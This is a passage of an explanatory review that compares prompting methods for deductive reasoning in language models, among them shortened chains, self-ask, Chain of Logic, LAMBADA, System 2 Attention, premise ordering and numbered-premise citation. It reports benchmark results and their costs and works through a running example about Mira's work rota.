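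Stopping early makes a model answer Uncertain when the correct label is True or False, and inventing a rule does the reverse. Overall accuracy can hide both errors, so accuracy on each label is worth checking separately.

A correct label is also weaker evidence of sound reasoning on True-or-False questions than a correct number is in arithmetic. Wei and colleagues read 50 chains that had reached the right number on GSM8K, and 48 of them were sound. A bad chain is unlikely to reach the right number by luck, but it has an even chance of reaching the right True-or-False label. Saparov and He counted some proofs with invalid steps as correct because they also contained a valid path to the conclusion. They still considered label accuracy a good measure on PrOntoQA, since it closely followed the most lenient of their proof scores.

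### Shorter chains

Much of a chain is ordinary prose that isn't needed for the next step. *Chain of Draft* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) asks the model to think step by step but to use at most five words for each step, though nothing enforces this limit. The prompt also includes short drafts written by hand as examples. For Question A, the draft might be "Baker → early riser. Early riser → no nights. No nights → day rota. Answer: True", which takes about 20 tokens, a third of the full chain.

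On GSM8K, this method cut GPT-4o's output by almost 80%, from 205 tokens to 44, but accuracy fell from 95.4% to 91.1%, which roughly doubled the number of wrong answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results were nearly the same. The method did better on easier tasks. Both models stayed at 100% accuracy on the coin problem, and on a test of whether sentences about sport are plausible, Claude's accuracy rose from 93.2% to 97.3% while its output fell from 189 tokens to 14.

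Saving tokens this way reduced accuracy much more in two situations. Without examples in the prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65.5% on GSM8K, hardly better than the 61.9% it got by answering directly and far below the 90.4% it got with full CoT. Models with three billion parameters or fewer lost a lot of accuracy even with examples; Llama 3.2 3B, for instance, fell from 70.7% to 52.5%. Xu and colleagues suspect that models have seen few drafts of this kind in training.

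*Sketch-of-Thought* (Aytes, Baek and Hwang, 2025) uses three styles of shorthand instead of a word limit. One links concepts with arrows, one writes equations, and one uses technical abbreviations. A small separate model picks the style for each question, usually arrows for logic questions. Aytes and colleagues compared Sketch-of-Thought with full CoT, Chain of Draft and a 45-word limit on the whole chain. The table gives averages over seven models.

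| Prompt | Logic: accuracy | Logic: output tokens | Maths: accuracy | Maths: output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full CoT | 64.7% | 291 | 80.0% | 219 |
| Chain of Draft | 63.8% | 58 | 69.2% | 66 |
| 45-word limit | 63.6% | 73 | 76.6% | 90 |
| Sketch-of-Thought | 62.8% | 75 | 78.0% | 78 |

On logic, all three short forms cut output by about three-quarters and lowered accuracy by one or two points on average, but some models lost more. With Sketch-of-Thought, Llama 3.2 11B fell from 50.3% to 45.3% and Qwen 2.5 7B from 63.2% to 59.8%, while GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the largest Qwen model lost at most 1.6 points. With the 45-word limit, Claude lost more than ten points. Each logic score is based on 300 questions, so a five-point drop on one model could be chance.

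The logic questions came from LogiQA and ReClor, two collections of exam questions that mix deduction with judging everyday arguments. Neither paper used any of the six deductive test sets described earlier, so it is unclear whether their results hold for deduction, where shorthand tends to drop small words that the logic depends on. For example, shortening P5 to "day rota → bicycle" drops "some", which leads to the wrong answer to Question B.

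The saving also depends on how long the original chains were. *SketchThinker-R1* (2026) tests Chain of Draft on questions about images with a seven-billion-parameter model. Ordinary chains averaged only 128 to 173 tokens. Chain of Draft cut token use by 44% to 59% and lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 4.2 points, depending on the test.

### Zero-shot CoT against longer prompts

Instead of shortening the chain, a user can write a more elaborate prompt. Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025) tested whether this is worthwhile in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, using HELM, a framework for running many models on the same benchmarks. A structured prompt here is a fixed template with labelled fields. They compared HELM's standard prompt, the template alone, the template with zero-shot CoT, and two automatic methods that search for good worked examples, one of which also rewrites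 the instruction.

Across six models and seven benchmarks, the standard prompt averaged 60.5%, the template alone 61.4% and zero-shot CoT 66.2%. The automatic methods averaged 66.3% but added more than 1,700 tokens to each prompt, compared with 164 for zero-shot CoT, so Aali and colleagues call zero-shot CoT the most cost-effective choice. The one reasoning model, o3 Mini, scored slightly lower with the CoT prompt than with the template alone.

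This calculation leaves out the cost of the reasoning itself, because Aali and colleagues counted only the tokens added to the prompt. They capped outputs below 200 tokens. Asking for reasoning adds 26 tokens to the template, which cost $0.00005 at the invented prices, but a 200-token response would cost $0.002, about forty times as much. Zero-shot CoT still looks like better value than the automatic methods, which also make the model write its reasoning, but its advantage over a direct answer is smaller than the comparison suggests.

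The benchmarks covered mathematics, science and medicine, but none was purely deductive. The cap would matter on a deductive test, because GPT-4o's chains of thought on FOLIO in the 2024 experiments averaged 1,583 characters before the answer, well over 200 tokens.

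## Sub-questions: self-ask and its variants

Self-ask is a few-shot prompt that makes the model pose follow-up questions and answer each one before it answers the original question, whereas a chain-of-thought prompt lets the model decide which steps to write down. *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* (Press et al., 2022) introduced self-ask for factual questions, and the evidence that it helps with deduction is much weaker.

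### The template

Suppose the question is when the author of *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas* was born. A self-ask response can have six lines:

| Line | What the model writes |
|---|---|
| Follow-up questions needed? | Yes |
| Follow-up | Who wrote *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas*? |
| Intermediate answer | John Boyne |
| Follow-up | When was John Boyne born? |
| Intermediate answer | 1971 |
| Final answer | 1971 |

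The prompt contains one or more solved examples in this layout, followed by the new question. The model continues the pattern, adding as many follow-ups as the question requires, so the method takes one call.

### The compositionality gap

A model may know that John Boyne wrote a book and know when he was born, yet give the wrong year when asked when the book's author was born. The compositionality gap measures how often this happens. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) takes the cases where a model answers both single-fact questions, or hops, correctly and calculates the share where it gets the combined question wrong. If a model gets both hops right in 80 cases and the combined question right in 48 of those, the gap is 40%.

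Press and colleagues found the gap in the GPT-3 family. Khandelwal and Pavlick measured it in newer models on four tasks: two factual, one arithmetic, and one that asked for the Spanish translation of a word's opposite. The prompt showed ten examples with only the final answers. The gap fell from 72% in the smallest Llama 3 model to 39% in the largest, but there was no improvement between 70 and 405 billion parameters. The gap was smaller in reasoning models than in ordinary models of the same generation, at 18% for o4-mini compared with 49% for GPT-4o, and 31% for DeepSeek-R1 compared with 41% for DeepSeek-V3.

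One cause may be that a model often retrieves the linking fact (here, John Boyne) but fails to use it later in its computation, as *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports. Writing the name down helps, as in any chain of thought, but self-ask also makes the model state what it needs to find out next. Self-ask did better than chain-of-thought on multi-hop factual questions, according to the review of earlier work in *Chain of Logic* (Servantez, Barrow and colleagues, 2024).

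*Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) uses a more recent, related method with three calls. The first obtains the linking fact, the second poses the other sub-question with that fact inserted, and the third provides both sub-questions with their answers and requests the final answer. The paper found that models failed up to 18% of two-hop questions even though they could answer both parts.

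All of this concerns facts the model learned in training. In a deductive task, the premises are already in the prompt, and the hard part is reading and combining them.

### Self-ask on a deductive task

The sub-questions about John Boyne run forwards, because the model can answer the first one at once and use the result in the next. If the model starts from the goal of a deductive problem, it usually can't answer its first sub-question until it has answered all the others. In this method, called backward chaining, the model finds a rule that would establish the goal, makes that rule's condition the new goal, and repeats until a stated fact establishes the current goal. Forward chaining starts from the facts and applies rules until the goal appears. Most chains of thought run forwards, including the earlier one for Mira.

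For Question A, whether Mira is on the day rota, a self-ask response could be:

> Follow-up: What would put Mira on the day rota? Answer: By P4, not working nights. Follow-up: What would show that Mira does not work nights? Answer: By P3, being an early riser. Follow-up: What would make Mira an early riser? Answer: By P2, being a baker. Follow-up: Is Mira a baker? Answer: Yes, by P1. So Mira is an early riser, does not work nights and is on the day rota. Final answer: True

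This answer has 74 words, or about 99 tokens, compared with about 61 tokens for the ordinary chain. A solved example of similar size would add roughly 180 tokens to the prompt. At the invented prices used earlier, the answer costs about $0.0015, twice as much as zero-shot chain-of-thought.

Working backwards avoids some useless steps. A forward chain might use a premise such as "All bakers wear aprons", but a backward chain doesn't use it here because no sub-question is about aprons. The drawback is that when several rules lead to the same goal, the model has to try one, remember where it started, and go back if that rule fails.

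Question B, whether Mira owns a bicycle, shows a more serious risk. The natural follow-up is "What would make Mira own a bicycle?", and the correct response is that no premise gives such a condition. But the question implies that one exists, so a model may answer "Being on the day rota", which turns the "some" in P5 into "all". It may also ask how Mira gets to work and answer that early risers often cycle. Self-ask is meant to fill gaps in factual questions from memory, but doing so in a deductive task adds a premise that was not given.

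A prompt can require each intermediate answer to cite a premise or be marked "not stated". It should also have the model generate a sub-question about what would show that Mira does *not* own a bicycle. If the model finds no rule it can use to show either that she owns one or that she doesn't, the answer is Uncertain. With plain if-then rules, reaching that answer takes very little work, whereas a forward chain has to derive every available fact first.

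### A direct comparison on legal rules

Servantez and colleagues compared self-ask with chain-of-thought on eight tasks from LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tests. Each question gives a rule and some facts and asks whether the rule applies. This is close to deduction, although some questions also require adding up sums of money. The rule for personal jurisdiction, for instance, has the logical form A or (B and C). A court has jurisdiction over a defendant if the defendant lives in its state, or if the defendant has sufficient contacts there and the claim arose from those contacts.

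Their own method, Chain of Logic, makes the model carry out six steps in one response:

1. Label the rule, the facts and the question.
2. Split the rule into its elements (A, B and C).
3. Write the logical expression that connects them.
4. Turn each element into a question and answer it with a reason.
5. Put the answers into the expression, for example "True or (False and False)".
6. Work out the result, here True.

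Step 4 is essentially self-ask. The other steps make sure the model writes a sub-question about every element and combines the answers correctly. Each few-shot prompt contained one solved example, about a different rule from the one in the question. The table gives accuracy averaged over the three rules.

| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 2 70B | Mistral 7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 76.3% | 90.4% | 74.2% | 60.8% | 75.4% |
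| Example with bare answer | 72.6% | 88.6% | 65.1% | 45.5% | 68.0% |
| Chain-of-thought | 70.1% | 89.1% | 71.8% | 46.4% | 69.4% |
| Self-ask | 68.2% | 86.3% | 67.5% | 46.5% | 67.1% |
| Chain of Logic | 87.0% | 92.3% | 74.6% | 63.1% | 79.3% |

Self-ask scored below chain-of-thought on three of the four models, and both did worse than giving the question without an example. The gap between self-ask and chain-of-thought could be due to chance. Two of the three rules have only 50 and 54 questions but count for two-thirds of the average, so a score of 70% on one model is uncertain by about six points either way.

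Self-ask often split the rule wrongly or left part of it out. In one case, GPT-4 generated sub-questions for two of the three elements and omitted whether the defendant had sufficient contacts with the state. Its sub-answers already showed that the defendant lived there, which was enough by itself to satisfy the rule, but its final answer was still wrong. Correct sub-answers are therefore not enough if the model mishandles the "and" and "or" between them.

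Chain of Logic's large gain on GPT-3.5 is only partly a gain in logic, since its advantage was greatest on tasks that required adding the amounts of several claims. It led the next-best method by 36 points on one of these tasks. It beat the best alternative prompt for each model by 1.7 points on GPT-4 and by less than half a point on the two open models.

### Least-to-most: all the sub-problems first

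Self-ask chooses each question after seeing the previous answer. *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) introduced least-to-most prompting, which uses one call to list the sub-problems from easiest to hardest. Further calls solve them in order, each with the earlier answers in its prompt.

Least-to-most prompting works very well when the wording of the problem shows how to divide it. In one task, the model had to join the last letters of a list of words, and the examples in the prompt had only two and three words. On four-word lists, a GPT-3 model scored 84.2% with chain-of-thought and 94.0% with least-to-most. On twelve-word lists, the scores were 31.8% and 74.0%, and giving chain-of-thought eight examples instead of two raised its score only to 38.4%. On SCAN, where the model must turn commands such as "look thrice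 after jump" into sequences of actions, least-to-most scored 99.7% and chain-of-thought 16.2%.

The comparison gives least-to-most more model calls, about thirteen for a twelve-word list, while chain-of-thought gets one. The tasks also differ from deduction, because a list of words can be split without solving the problem, whereas listing the sub-problems for Question A (early riser, not working nights, day rota) already requires finding the proof. *LogicTree* (2025) makes a similar point about asking a model to rank premises by usefulness, because ranking them well requires already knowing how to reach the proof.

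### SR-FoT: questions that produce premises

A syllogism combines a general rule, the major premise, with a specific fact, the minor premise. *SR-FoT* (Wan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) builds a five-call method around this form. The model explains the original question, proposes a major premise, writes a question to find the minor premise, answers it, and draws the conclusion. Each call includes only the material needed for that step. The last call, for example, includes the original question and the two premises but not the earlier explanation.

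SR-FoT beat a single chain of thought in all nine combinations of three models (GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V2 and Qwen 1.5 32B) and three test sets (ScienceQA, StrategyQA and BoolQ, which cover science, general knowledge and reading comprehension). The average gain was only 1.5 points, and the largest was on ScienceQA with DeepSeek-V2, from 88.6% to 91.8%. SR-FoT compares better with self-consistency, because with five calls it averaged half a point more than a vote over ten chains of thought.

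These are knowledge questions, and the method lets the model supply the major premise from its own knowledge. This is useful for a science question but not allowed in a deductive task. On Question B, asking for a major premise would encourage the model to supply "Everyone on the day rota owns a bicycle", the same mistake that self-ask encourages.

### LAMBADA: backward chaining with separate calls

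Instead of asking a model to organise a backward search itself, Kazemi, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *LAMBADA*, had a program run the search and call the model for four small jobs:

- **Fact Check** looks for a stated fact that proves or disproves the goal.
- **Rule Selection** finds the rules whose conclusions match the goal.
- **Goal Decomposition** turns a rule's conditions into new goals.
- **Sign Agreement** checks whether the rule supports the goal or its opposite. For the goal "Mira works nights", P3 matches but has the opposite sign, so proving that Mira is an early riser disproves the goal.

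The program tries shorter rules first and backtracks if one fails. When it runs out of rules or reaches a depth limit, it returns Unknown. This procedure takes about 18 calls on Question A: eight to check facts, four to select rules, three to form new goals and three to check signs. Most of these calls have to wait for an earlier one to finish.

With PaLM 540B, LAMBADA was 44% more accurate than chain-of-thought on five-hop ProofWriter problems with all three labels, 37% more accurate on five-hop PrOntoQA, and 43% more accurate on ParaRules, a version of ProofWriter reworded by people. These gains are relative, so a 44% gain on a score of 50% would give 72%.

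Chain-of-thought did much better when Kazemi and colleagues removed the Unknown problems, but when they read 50 five-hop answers with the correct label, only 28% had a correct proof. Many of the others relied on an invented fact or rule. LAMBADA's proofs were mostly correct.

Kazemi and colleagues conclude from tests of their backward-chaining method, LAMBADA, that backward chaining suits language models better than forward chaining. But the forward method they tested, Selection-Inference, was weak. It repeatedly chooses some premises and derives one new fact from them, and it often derived the same fact again. *LogicTree* later compared LAMBADA with stronger forward methods and found that LAMBADA's proofs were less accurate. It attributes this to models making more mistakes on individual backward steps and to backward search needing more steps.

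The benefit also depended on dividing the work into separate calls. When Kazemi and colleagues simply wrote the example proofs backwards in a chain-of-thought prompt, label accuracy hardly changed overall, but the proofs became much worse. The later method HBLR also reasons backward.

### Forward and backward instructions in one prompt

Another option, which uses fewer tokens, is to describe the search procedure in the prompt and let the model carry it out in one response. McGinness and Baumgartner (2024) tested this in *Steamroller Problems* on PrOntoQA problems of one to three hops, with irrelevant premises and rules that contradict common knowledge, such as "Each sheep is a feline". Their bottom-up prompt explains forward chaining, and their top-down prompt explains backward chaining. They extended the tests to newer models in two 2025 papers, *Large Language Models' Reasoning Stalls*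 and *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?* The table combines results from the three papers. Each score is based on about 300 problems.

| Model | CoT, no example | CoT, one example | Bottom-up | Top-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (2023) | 65% | 66% | 69% | 56% |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 75% | 94% | 95% | 99% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 93% | 93% | 95% | 95% |
| Claude 3 Opus (2024) | 84% | 85% | 97% | 95% |
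| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 86% | 92% | 98% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 96% | 92% | 97% | 97% |

Bottom-up instructions were the safer choice because they matched or beat chain-of-thought on every model, and they added 12 points on Claude 3 Opus. Top-down instructions gave GPT-4 its best score, but GPT-3.5 scored close to chance with them. McGinness and Baumgartner think top-down reasoning is hard for models because it requires backtracking from dead ends and keeping track of which routes have been tried.

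The bottom-up and top-down instructions are both long: GPT-4's prompts averaged 503 and 499 tokens, compared with 158 for plain chain-of-thought. Output length affects the cost more. GPT-4 wrote 123 tokens with plain chain-of-thought, only 92 when given a worked example, and 250 with top-down. At the invented prices, chain-of-thought costs about $0.0015 per question with or without the example, and top-down costs $0.0035, so one worked example gave GPT-4 most of the improvement at no extra cost.

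GPT-4's 99% is also poor evidence for backward chaining, because only 46% of its correct answers to the top-down prompt contained the required steps in the required order.

The top-down prompt contains a logical error. It tells the model that, given the rule "Birds swim", it can replace the question "Does Sam not swim?" with "Is Sam not a bird?". This is invalid because Sam could be a fish. The replacement is safe only under a closed-world assumption, where anything that can't be proved is false. The scoring also counted "cannot be determined" as False. The prompt is likely to give wrong answers on problems with an Uncertain label.

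The 2024 paper reports a weak link between sound reasoning and correct answers. For the three models from 2023, the correlation between including every required step and getting the right label was below 0.3, and in half the cases it was near zero. The GPT-4 figure is hard to interpret because only 33 of its 888 answers to the strategy prompts were wrong. The models from 2024 showed weak to medium correlations.

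*Large Language Models' Reasoning Stalls* argues that progress had stopped, but it covers only December 2023 to August 2024. When the prompt gave no instructions, GPT-4o scored 93% and GPT-4 scored 83%. McGinness and Baumgartner attribute this gain to GPT-4o reasoning without being asked, since it wrote 300 tokens and GPT-4 wrote about two. But Claude 3 Opus wrote 316 tokens and only matched GPT-4, and Llama 3.1 405B scored 73%. When the prompt included an example or a strategy, no 2024 model was significantly better than GPT-4.

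Results in McGinness and Baumgartner's next paper made that conclusion outdated. In June 2025, given only the problem, DeepSeek-R1 scored 94.3%, OpenAI's o3 96.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 98.7%. These scores left little room for a prompt to improve accuracy on problems this short. Bottom-up instructions raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score to 100%, but they also raised its average output from 214 tokens to 1,262.

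A brief search found no tests of self-ask on deductive tasks with models from 2025 or 2026. Its reported advantage over chain-of-thought comes from tests of older models on factual questions.

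## Cleaning the context first: System 2 Attention and premise selection

Qi and colleagues improved GPT-4o's score on hard ProverQA problems by removing the irrelevant premises. They knew which premises each proof needed because they had generated the problems, but someone with a new problem doesn't have that information. System 2 Attention (S2A) has the model remove irrelevant text itself, in a separate call before it answers.

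### The two calls

Weston and Sukhbaatar (2023), in *System 2 Attention (Is Something You Might Need Too)*, describe the method as two steps:

x′ = S2A(x), then y = LLM(x′)

Here x is the user's whole text, x′ is the model's rewrite of it, and y is the answer. In the first call, the model is prompted to extract the part of the text that is unbiased and not the user's opinion, so that this part alone would be good context for an unbiased answer. The model puts the context under one label and the question under another. In a variant for maths problems, it is prompted to extract the related and useful part instead. The second call contains only the rewrite, so the model cannot use anything the rewrite left out.

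"Attention" is also the name of the mechanism a language model uses to weigh earlier tokens when it computes the next one. S2A changes the text that goes into that mechanism, not the mechanism itself. "System 2" is a term from psychology for slow, deliberate thinking.

### Three experiments, none on deduction

Weston and Sukhbaatar tested S2A with Llama 2 70B, a model from 2023, on three tasks.

The factual test had 200 questions, with opinions inserted such as "I think the answer is Johnny Depp but I'm really not sure". The model got 62.8% right with the opinions in place, 80.3% with S2A and 82.0% without the opinions. A single call with an added instruction to answer without bias reached 71.7%, while "Let's think step by step" didn't help. When S2A's second call contained both the original text and the rewrite, accuracy was only 74.5%, apparently because the opinion could still influence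 the answer.

The arithmetic test used 100 school maths problems, each with one irrelevant sentence. For example, a problem about sweets also mentioned how many books someone had. When the irrelevant sentence was on the same topic as the problem, S2A raised accuracy from 51.7% to 61.3%. When it was on a random topic, the gain was about 12 points. Telling the model to ignore irrelevant text did not consistently improve accuracy. With 100 problems, each score is uncertain by about ten points either way, though the difference between methods is less uncertain because they were tested on the same problems.

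In the third test, the model commented on 200 arguments that the user claimed to like, dislike, have written or not have written. GPT-4 rated the quality of the comments about the same with and without S2A. Their objectivity (neutral tone) rose from 2.23 to 3.82 out of 5 with S2A, above the 3.0 the model scored with no opinion in the prompt. This may be because S2A can change the request. In one published rewrite, a request for a brief comment on an argument about renewable energy became a question about the limitations of renewable energy.

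None of these was a multi-step deductive benchmark. The maths problems come closest, but a reader can usually discard the extra sentence without solving the problem, which is often impossible in a deductive task.

### Deleting a premise that the proof needs

Suppose someone adds "My colleague is sure Mira works nights" to the five premises about Mira and then asks Question A, whether she is on the day rota. The added sentence reports an opinion, so the correct answer is still True. A model that treats the opinion as a fact will have contradictory premises, because P1, P2 and P3 imply that Mira does not work nights. A good rewrite removes the colleague's opinion and copies P1 to P5 unchanged.

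A bad rewrite also removes P3, "No early riser works nights". P3 mentions neither Mira nor the rota, and it is about night work, like the opinion the model is supposed to remove. The second call then has only P1, P2, P4 and P5. They show that Mira is an early riser but not whether she works nights, so the model can't apply P4. A model that reasons perfectly in the second call will answer Uncertain, which is the correct answer to the shortened problem.

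P3 matters because, by P2, Mira is an early riser, and P4 requires someone who doesn't work nights. Noticing this is most of the proof. In a deduction, it often becomes clear which premises are relevant only after the proof is found. Least-to-most prompting faces the same obstacle because it lists the sub-problems before solving them.

Deleting premises never makes a new statement provable. On an open-world reading, a deletion can therefore change an answer from True or False to Uncertain, but not the reverse. Overall accuracy may not show these errors clearly if the test set has many Uncertain answers. Paraphrasing can cause errors in both directions, for example by changing "some" in P5 to "all".

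For deduction, a safer prompt would tell the model to remove only text that states no fact or rule, such as opinions and greetings, and to copy everything else word for word. Weston and Sukhbaatar noticed that weaker models sometimes cut off the end of a long text when copying it, but they did not measure how often.

### Selection-Inference: choosing premises at each step

*Selection-Inference* (Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins, 2022) chooses premises afresh at every hop and deletes none. Each hop has two steps. In the selection step, the model receives the question and all the premises and picks the few it needs next. In the inference step, it receives only those few and writes one new fact. A program adds the fact to the premises and repeats the process.

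On Question A, the model would first select P1 and P2 and infer that Mira is an early riser. P3 had no obvious connection to Mira at the start, but it now shares the words "early riser" with the newest fact. If the model does not select P3 at this step, it can still do so at the next one.

When the model wrote its selections freely, it often made up facts. Creswell and colleagues therefore had a program choose the statement from the context that had the highest probability under the model. Their method runs for a fixed number of steps and treats the last inference as the answer, so it isn't designed for questions whose answer is Uncertain. A follow-up, *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models* (2022), keeps the rule that selections must come from the context. DetermLR, a later method covered in the next section, sorts the premises by priority.

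Creswell and colleagues tested a model with seven billion parameters on ten tasks, most of them deductive. Selection-Inference averaged 58.8%, compared with 41.3% for chain-of-thought and 2.9% for direct prompting. A model 40 times larger scored 44.0% with chain-of-thought. Selection-Inference answered every question correctly on a simple deduction task from bAbI, a collection of short reasoning problems. On ProofWriter it scored 57.9%, compared with 15.7% for chain-of-thought on the same seven-billion-parameter model.

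The baseline scores are very low partly because the scoring required an exact match with the expected text. When the researchers instead had the small model choose among the possible answers, direct prompting scored 57.3% on the ten tasks, 1.4 points below Selection-Inference. That comparison favours direct prompting, because Selection-Inference still had to write out its answers. Even so, most of Selection-Inference's 56-point gain over direct prompting cannot come from better reasoning.

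Creswell and colleagues also trained separate selection and inference models on ProofWriter, which raised accuracy to 79.0%. The inference model was more than 99% accurate after 300 training steps. The selection model trained for 40,000 steps and was still less accurate on deeper problems. They write that early selections in a long proof were hard because they require planning. S2A has to make all its selections at the start.

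### Premise order

Chen, Chi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models* that reordering the premises can change accuracy, even when none are removed. Their problems use invented words, as in "If fum, then wozz", and have proofs of 4 to 12 rules. The forward order lists the rules as the proof uses them, the backward order reverses this, and three shuffled orders fall in between. The researchers also added 0, 5 or 10 rules that the proof doesn't need. Every conclusion was provable, and an answer counted as correct only if its whole proof was valid. The table shows accuracy on the 12-rule problems.

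| Unneeded rules | GPT-4 Turbo: forward | GPT-4 Turbo: backward | GPT-4 Turbo: shuffled | PaLM 2-L: forward | PaLM 2-L: backward | PaLM 2-L: shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.5% | 84.0% | 80.8% | 88.0% | 57.5% | 66.5% |
| 5 | 80.5% | 72.5% | 57.2% | 64.0% | 32.5% | 38.2% |
| 10 | 57.5% | 46.5% | 40.0% | 36.5% | 15.5% | 18.2% |

GPT-4 Turbo scored at least 97% in every condition on the 4-rule problems, so neither effect is likely to appear on a problem as short as Mira's.

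Invented facts were usually the most common error. Models tended to use the rules in the order given, and when the next rule didn't apply yet, they sometimes made up the fact it needed. On the 12-rule problems without extra rules, PaLM 2-L made this error in 8.5% of its answers with the rules in forward order and 30.0% with them in backward order.

Reordering also lowered GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy on school maths problems, from 94.1% to 85.0%. This drop probably overstates the effect of ordinary reordering, because the researchers searched for orders that made a model fail.

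A rewrite that removes useless premises could in principle also put the rest in the best order. But the best order is the one in which the proof uses them, and the model doesn't have the proof yet.

### Newer models

Current models are less sensitive to layout, particularly when they reason before answering. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang and Zhai (2026) described a line of people and asked which of the two at the ends was in front. Reshuffling the premises changed the GPT models' accuracy by at most 1.4 points. Both orders were random and neither followed the proof, so this doesn't contradict the 2024 result.

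Wording mattered more. Changing every "A is in front of B" to "B is behind A" lowered GPT-4.1's score by a further 9.1 points and GPT-5's, with reasoning set to minimal, by 11.2. This is another reason for a cleaning step to copy premises rather than paraphrase them.

With more reasoning, this sensitivity mainly increased token use. Jiang and Zhai tested GPT-5.4 on lines of up to 1,024 people, using the original wording and a version with some premises reversed. At high reasoning effort, it scored 99.9% on the original and 99.4% on the altered version, but its reasoning tokens rose from 2,052 to 3,455. With 2,048 people, the scores were 94.0% and 65.0%, although the researchers also changed how they chose which premises to reverse. A single premise about a person at one end of the line is enough to answer these questions, so they test careful reading more than long chains of deduction.

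Accuracy can also stay stable while individual answers change. When Jiang and Zhai added irrelevant premises, 14.8% of GPT-5-mini's answers went from right to wrong and 14.6% from wrong to right. Some of these changes are probably random, since the model's answers vary between runs.

*The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (Islam, Ameen and Hamid, 2026) tested 16 downloadable models on a four-hop problem with up to 128 unrelated rules. Nine never fell below 95% accuracy. Reasoning models had no clear advantage. DeepSeek-R1 14B dropped to 65% with 64 unrelated rules, while Mistral 7B, a small model without reasoning training, stayed at 95% or above.

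These scores are weaker evidence than they look, because the correct answer was always True. In another part of the test, one premise contradicted the chain and the expected answer was Indeterminate. All seven models without reasoning training scored close to zero on that part, usually because they answered True. The prompt included no instructions for handling contradictions, but a model that habitually answers True would produce the same pattern of scores.

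Other tests found larger effects, some of them in the opposite direction:

- In *RiddleBench* (2025), shuffling the clues lowered the score of QwQ 32B, a reasoning model, from 42.5% to 35.8% on family-relationship puzzles and from 17.7% to 14.0% on seating puzzles. One misleading sentence lowered accuracy in most categories but raised it by 2.7 points on the family puzzles.
- *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that reversing the premises significantly reduced fallacies in most of the models tested.
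- On five-step arithmetic problems in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025), the share of problems that Grok 3 Beta solved with correct steps fell from 43% with one irrelevant statement to 19% with fifteen.

*Investigating the Robustness of Deductive Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) found that adding noise to deductive problems hurt only the methods that translate the text into formal logic. If that result holds more widely, cleaning the text will help those methods more than it helps ordinary chain-of-thought prompting.

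### The cost of cleaning

The first S2A call writes out all the context it keeps, which adds roughly that many output tokens before any reasoning starts. For Question A with the colleague's sentence added, the call reads about 200 tokens, half of them instructions, and writes about 80. At the invented prices used earlier, it costs $0.0012. Answering from the rewrite with a chain of thought costs another $0.0008, bringing the total to $0.0020, two and a half times the cost of the chain alone. A reasoning model that uses 1,000 reasoning tokens per call would add another $0.01 to the cost of the cleaning call.

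The cost rises with the length of the text. Keeping 2,000 tokens of a 3,000-token document costs $0.02 in output alone. Weston and Sukhbaatar suggest having the model write only the parts to leave out. If the premises are numbered, the model could list the numbers to delete, and a program could remove those premises. This takes a few tokens and avoids copying errors, but the model could still delete P3.

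Selection-Inference needs at least six calls for the three hops of Question A, and the model rereads all the premises in each selection call. Weston and Sukhbaatar compared S2A only with single-call prompts, so their results don't show whether it would beat a vote over several chains with the same number of tokens.

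## Writing the premises down in a structured form

A structured premise prompt keeps every premise. The model numbers the premises, or receives them already numbered, and cites the ones each reasoning step depends on by number. The model still does the deduction itself, whereas *Logic-LM* passes translated premises to a solver.

### Numbered premises and cited steps

*Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Ling, Fang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a format called Natural Program. The model writes a numbered list of the premises and the question, followed by numbered reasoning steps. Each step cites the smallest set of earlier lines that supports it. The last step also cites the question and gives the answer.

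If the user has already numbered the premises about Mira, a response to Question A (whether she is on the day rota) could be:

> S1 (by P1, P2): Mira is an early riser. S2 (by S1, P3): Mira does not work nights. S3 (by S2, P4): Mira is on the day rota. Answer: True

This uses about 55 tokens, slightly fewer than the ordinary chain of thought, because a short citation replaces each restated rule. Natural Program itself would use about 125, since the model copies out the premises and the question first.

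Question B (whether she owns a bicycle) takes about 90 tokens:

> S1 (by P1, P2): Mira is an early riser. S2 (by S1, P3): Mira does not work nights. S3 (by S2, P4): Mira is on the day rota. S4 (by P5): At least one person on the day rota owns a bicycle. Nothing shows that this person is Mira, or that Mira has no bicycle. Answer: Uncertain

An easy mistake here would be "S4 (by S3, P5): Mira owns a bicycle". A reader needs to check only S3 and P5 to see that the step doesn't follow, because P5 is about "some people". In an ordinary chain, the reader would first have to work out which premise the model was using.

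Citations do not reveal the early stop described earlier, because a response to Question A that ended after S2 with the answer Uncertain would contain only valid, correctly cited steps.

Ling and colleagues used the citations to check the reasoning automatically. A separate call received one step, along with only the premises that step cited, and judged whether the step followed. They tested this with GPT-3.5 on arithmetic, date and letter-joining problems. When the model checked a whole chain at once, it accepted 97% of the valid chains but caught only 7% of the flawed ones, for an accuracy of 52%. Checking single steps against their cited premises raised accuracy to 69%. When the model was given all the premises instead of only the cited ones, accuracy was just 57%.

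Better checking did not produce more correct answers. On the letter-joining task, a vote over ten ordinary chains scored 81.6%, and a vote over ten chains in the Natural Program format scored 93.0%. Discarding the chains that failed a check lowered this to 92.6%. One reason is that a chain can reach the right answer with a faulty citation. In one rainfall problem, the model correctly subtracted 0.35 inches from 0.81 but cited only one of the two premises, and the check rejected it. The checks also take a lot of computation. Ling and colleagues took three judgements on each step, or 90 for ten chains of three steps.

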